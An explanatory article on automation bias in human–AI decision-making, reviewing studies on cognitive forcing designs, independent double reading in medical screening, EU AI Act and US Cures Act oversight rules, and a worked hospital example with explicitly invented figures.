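Cognitive forcing designs make people stop and think before accepting an answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. In one-off decisions, according to *AI Watchdog*, these designs have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three such designs failed in an experiment where 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They did least for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

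The best recent trial of when to show AI advice found no clear benefit from having users answer first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to see a customized GPT-4's assessment either before or after giving their own. Both groups could then discuss the case with the model.

| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall diagnostic score | 85% | 82% |
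| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The three-point difference in scores was not statistically significant, but physicians who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was significant. Years of experience did not significantly affect the scores. In the one study Jackson and colleagues found on this question, clinicians also did better when the AI's recommendation came first.

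Answering first may still prevent accepted errors, despite these results. The researchers planted no mistakes in the AI's output, and the AI scored about 87% to 90% alone, so physicians usually gained by moving towards its answers. A design that makes people keep their own answers will look worse when the AI is more accurate than they are.

The trial also didn't keep the chatbot's opinion fully independent of the physician's. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. The chatbot had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view, but Everett and colleagues saw signs that it did not. A second opinion that partly copies the first can make a physician more confident without adding much evidence.

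Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't make someone look at the case again. Cîrlig and colleagues asked radiology residents why they had changed their first readings after seeing the AI's. When residents changed a mammogram's category, they sometimes said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

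Other forcing designs ask people to examine the AI's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. The design that focused on the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort, although users thought a "what if" design was more helpful. Familiarity with generative AI affected how likely people were to revise their judgements, but the design affected over-reliance more than familiarity did.

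### Keeping the two judgements separate

Another approach is to hide the AI's advice from people. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

In every dataset, this procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. It was also more accurate in almost every comparison where the advice came with an explanation. Berger and colleagues attribute the advantage to people's difficulty in telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The procedure doesn't require them to, because nobody decides whether to accept advice. Its weakness is that nobody else looks at the case when the first person and the AI make the same mistake.

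A reader who sees the AI's opinion may still correct it more readily than a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared mammograms that an AI had read first with ones a person had read first. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. The Greek teachers showed the opposite tendency with harsh marks, so professionals evidently defer to AI more than to colleagues in some settings but not all.

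Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because the AI wrongly flagged more healthy women. So a team that is good at correcting an AI's errors can still be less accurate with the AI if it makes too many of them.

Separate readings also create extra work when they conflict. The study cites the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which an AI replaced one of two radiologists. Cancer detection stayed about the same with half as many independent human readings, but 38% more cases needed a further decision.

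### What the rules in Europe and the United States require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and education. Developers must enable the people overseeing such a system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Under Article 26, organizations that use the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 4 covers AI systems in general and requires their developers and users to take steps to give staff enough AI literacy for their work.

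Article 4 of the EU AI Act took effect in February 2025. Under the original Act, most duties for high-risk AI would start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. It also proposed replacing companies' duty under Article 4 with a duty for governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. Organizations should therefore use the deadlines in the current amended text rather than the 2024 version.

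The evidence only modestly supports a duty based on awareness of automation bias. Explaining the bias to students reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and general warnings had inconsistent effects. AI literacy has a similar limit, as the AI-trained physicians in Lahore showed.

The requirement for competence is more promising, but Vicente and Matute note that current legislation doesn't define which skills overseers need or what counts as adequate supervision. A hospital could reasonably call the experienced English breast-screening readers competent, yet they missed most of the cancers that their AI had left unmarked. Testing whether overseers catch the system's known errors would give better evidence of competence than their job titles do.

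Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. With some exceptions for law enforcement and border control, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks should work better than having a pair look at one screen together, as the students did. But both people start from a match the AI has proposed, so their judgements are less independent than those in the procedure Berger and colleagues tested.

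American law puts more weight on whether a professional can review the advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers to support this review by describing the software's data and methods in plain language. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or that advises patients directly.

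Limiting the exemption to software for professionals makes sense, because a patient usually can't judge the medical reasons for a recommendation. But professionals who can review advice don't always do so, as the pilots with the false fire warning showed. The evidence on explanations suggests that showing a program's reasoning will do little to prevent over-reliance if checking it takes a doctor as long as diagnosing the patient from scratch. Regulators could ask developers to measure how long a review takes and how many wrong recommendations it catches.

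### A worked choice for a mixed team

Suppose a hospital has trainees and specialists who decide whether each scan needs follow-up, and an AI that is right on 90% of scans. Before deciding how staff should use the AI, the hospital tests both groups on old scans with known outcomes, some with the AI's advice and some without. The invented results below separate the scans the AI gets right from those it gets wrong, because the scans it gets wrong are often harder for people too.

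| Correct decisions | Trainees | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, on scans the AI gets right | 73% | 91% |
| Alone, on scans the AI gets wrong | 40% | 65% |
| Alone, on all scans (*U*) | 69.7% | 88.4% |
| Shown correct advice (*C*) | 92% | 94% |
| Shown wrong advice (*W*) | 30% | 50% |

Correct advice raises trainees' accuracy by 19 points, and wrong advice lowers it by 10. For specialists, the gain is 3 points and the loss is 15. Splitting the unaided baseline in this way changes the break-even formula to:

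Break-even accuracy = loss from wrong advice / (gain from correct advice + loss from wrong advice)

This gives about 34% for trainees and 83% for specialists. Showing the advice therefore currently helps both groups, though it barely helps specialists. If a new scanner lowered the AI's accuracy to 80%, the hospital should stop showing the advice to specialists but keep showing it to trainees.

The hospital can also keep the judgements separate. The figures below assume that one person's mistakes are unrelated to another's among scans of the same kind.

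| Procedure | Correct decisions | Specialist readings per 100 scans |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90.0% | 0 |
| Trainee sees the AI's advice | 85.8% | 0 |
| Specialist sees the AI's advice | 89.6% | 100 |
| Trainee and AI judge separately, and a specialist settles disagreements | 90.4% | 28 |
| Specialist and AI judge separately, and a second specialist settles disagreements | 93.5% | 115 |

For routine scans, a hospital could have a trainee and the AI assess each scan separately and send disagreements to a specialist. This is slightly more accurate than having a specialist read every scan with the AI's advice, and it takes less than a third of the specialist's time. It also lets trainees practise without help and learn later from confirmed results, which is safer than learning from the AI's answers.

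A specialist reviewing the AI's results is hardly more accurate than the AI alone. In every 100 scans, the specialist corrects about 2.6 of the AI's ten errors but overrules a correct result about 2.2 times. The hospital might therefore use two specialists for high-risk patients, for whom the extra three points of accuracy could justify the cost.

Some scans on which the trainee and the AI agree also need a second reader. Both are wrong on six of every 100 scans, and nobody else would see them. The two would agree on about 717 of every 1,000 scans. If specialists reread a random one in 20 of those without seeing the earlier answers, they would read 36 more scans and could expect about three to have been misread. This would correct few errors, but over several months it would show whether shared mistakes were becoming more common.

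The hospital should also make these calculations separately for missed disease and false alarms. An overall figure can hide the fact that a specialist dismisses false alarms easily but overlooks tumours the AI hasn't marked.

*W* is the hardest figure to measure, because a good AI seldom gives wrong advice. If the specialists' 50% came from 50 readings with wrong advice, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. With the other figures unchanged, their break-even accuracy could be anywhere from 25% to 91%, so the hospital couldn't tell whether an AI that is right 90% of the time helps them. With 500 such readings, the range would narrow to about 78% to 87%. Collecting those 500 from ordinary work would take about 5,000 scans at an error rate of 10%, so the hospital would do better to build a test set from the AI's known mistakes and update it whenever the software changes.
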